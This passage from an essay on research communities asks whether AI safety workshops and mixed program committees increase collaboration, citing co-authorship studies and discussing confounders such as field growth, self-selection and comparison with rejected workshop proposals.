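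Workshops could have contributed to this by introducing each group to the other's problems. But researchers can also pick up a topic by reading about it, and chatbots gave both fields the same systems to study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, which would raise similarity even if the research itself had not changed.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe "compartmentalized coexistence," in which groups share a conference without engaging with each other's arguments, for example by holding separate parallel panels. The 2019 workshop partly avoided this because its panels discussed how the two kinds of safety overlapped, but most of its papers dealt with one kind or the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would prefer structured disagreement, including workshops where the two sides argue directly and exercises in which they test the same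 system together.

### Companies and universities writing together

A committee with members from companies and universities might also lead to joint papers, but there is little evidence on this for safety research. Strauss and colleagues report in a footnote "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities they studied, although researchers constantly move from one to the other. They give no figure, and the remark is about generative AI research in general, of which safety was only a part.

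Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) provide a baseline for AI as a whole in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to classify the authors' institutions. They then divided the share of papers with both university and company authors by the share expected if authors teamed up at random. A result below 1 means less collaboration than chance would produce.

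The expected share of papers with both university and company authors depends on team size. If 80% of authors work at universities and 20% at companies, a paper with four randomly chosen authors has a 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59% chance of including both. The actual share was far lower, at about 26% in 2021 and 28% in 2025 after allowing for papers with unknown affiliations. The ratio of actual to expected share was well below 1 in all the major subfields that Maganur and Kejriwal examined.

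Random teams are a demanding standard, because people in any field write mostly with colleagues at their own institution. A low ratio in safety research would therefore be unremarkable unless it was lower than in AI generally. Neither study includes a ratio for safety research alone or a separate category for nonprofits. Nonprofits are especially hard to count in training programmes such as MATS, because a trainee may list a university and the mentor a company even though a nonprofit brought them together.

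Joint authorship may not change the research much. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined papers at AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2023. Academics led most collaborations with companies, and the content of the joint papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers. If the same is true of safety research, a workshop could bring company and university researchers together without making their work more varied. That would also be mildly reassuring to anyone who worries that company co-authors steer academics towards different topics.

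### Why a workshop's effect is hard to isolate

Growth in the field alone would produce many new collaborations. The number of safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's data rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. A group of workshop participants who wrote 10 joint papers in 2020 would need to write about 37 in 2024 to keep pace with that growth. Anyone who looked only at the participants might credit the workshop for the increase.

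The conferences' selection criteria can also produce mixed committees, so mixed committees and joint research could both become more common without either causing the other. Joint research can also lead to mixed committees, because researchers who already write with people at other organizations can easily assemble one.

People also choose whether to attend. A researcher who travels to a workshop on near-term and long-term safety is probably more open to working across that divide than one who doesn't, so simply comparing attendees with non-attendees would exaggerate the workshop's effect. The real effect may also be tiny relative to the data. A hundred attendees form 4,950 possible pairs. If five of those pairs wrote a paper together because they met at the workshop, that would be a good result for one day, but it would be almost invisible among the thousands of links in a co-authorship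 network.

The best available comparison may be with workshop proposals that were narrowly rejected. At ICML in 2026, roughly 26 teams got past the chairs' first reading but were not accepted. Researchers could follow the organizers and planned speakers on accepted and narrowly rejected proposals for several years and count the new joint papers in each group, excluding pairs who had already written together. Both groups would have wanted to run a workshop and worked in the same growing field.

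Only a few of those proposals would have been about safety, so the comparison would need several years of data or workshops on all subjects. It would also miss ordinary attendees, whose names don't appear in a proposal. And the conferences would have to share their rejected proposals, which the unsuccessful teams might not welcome.
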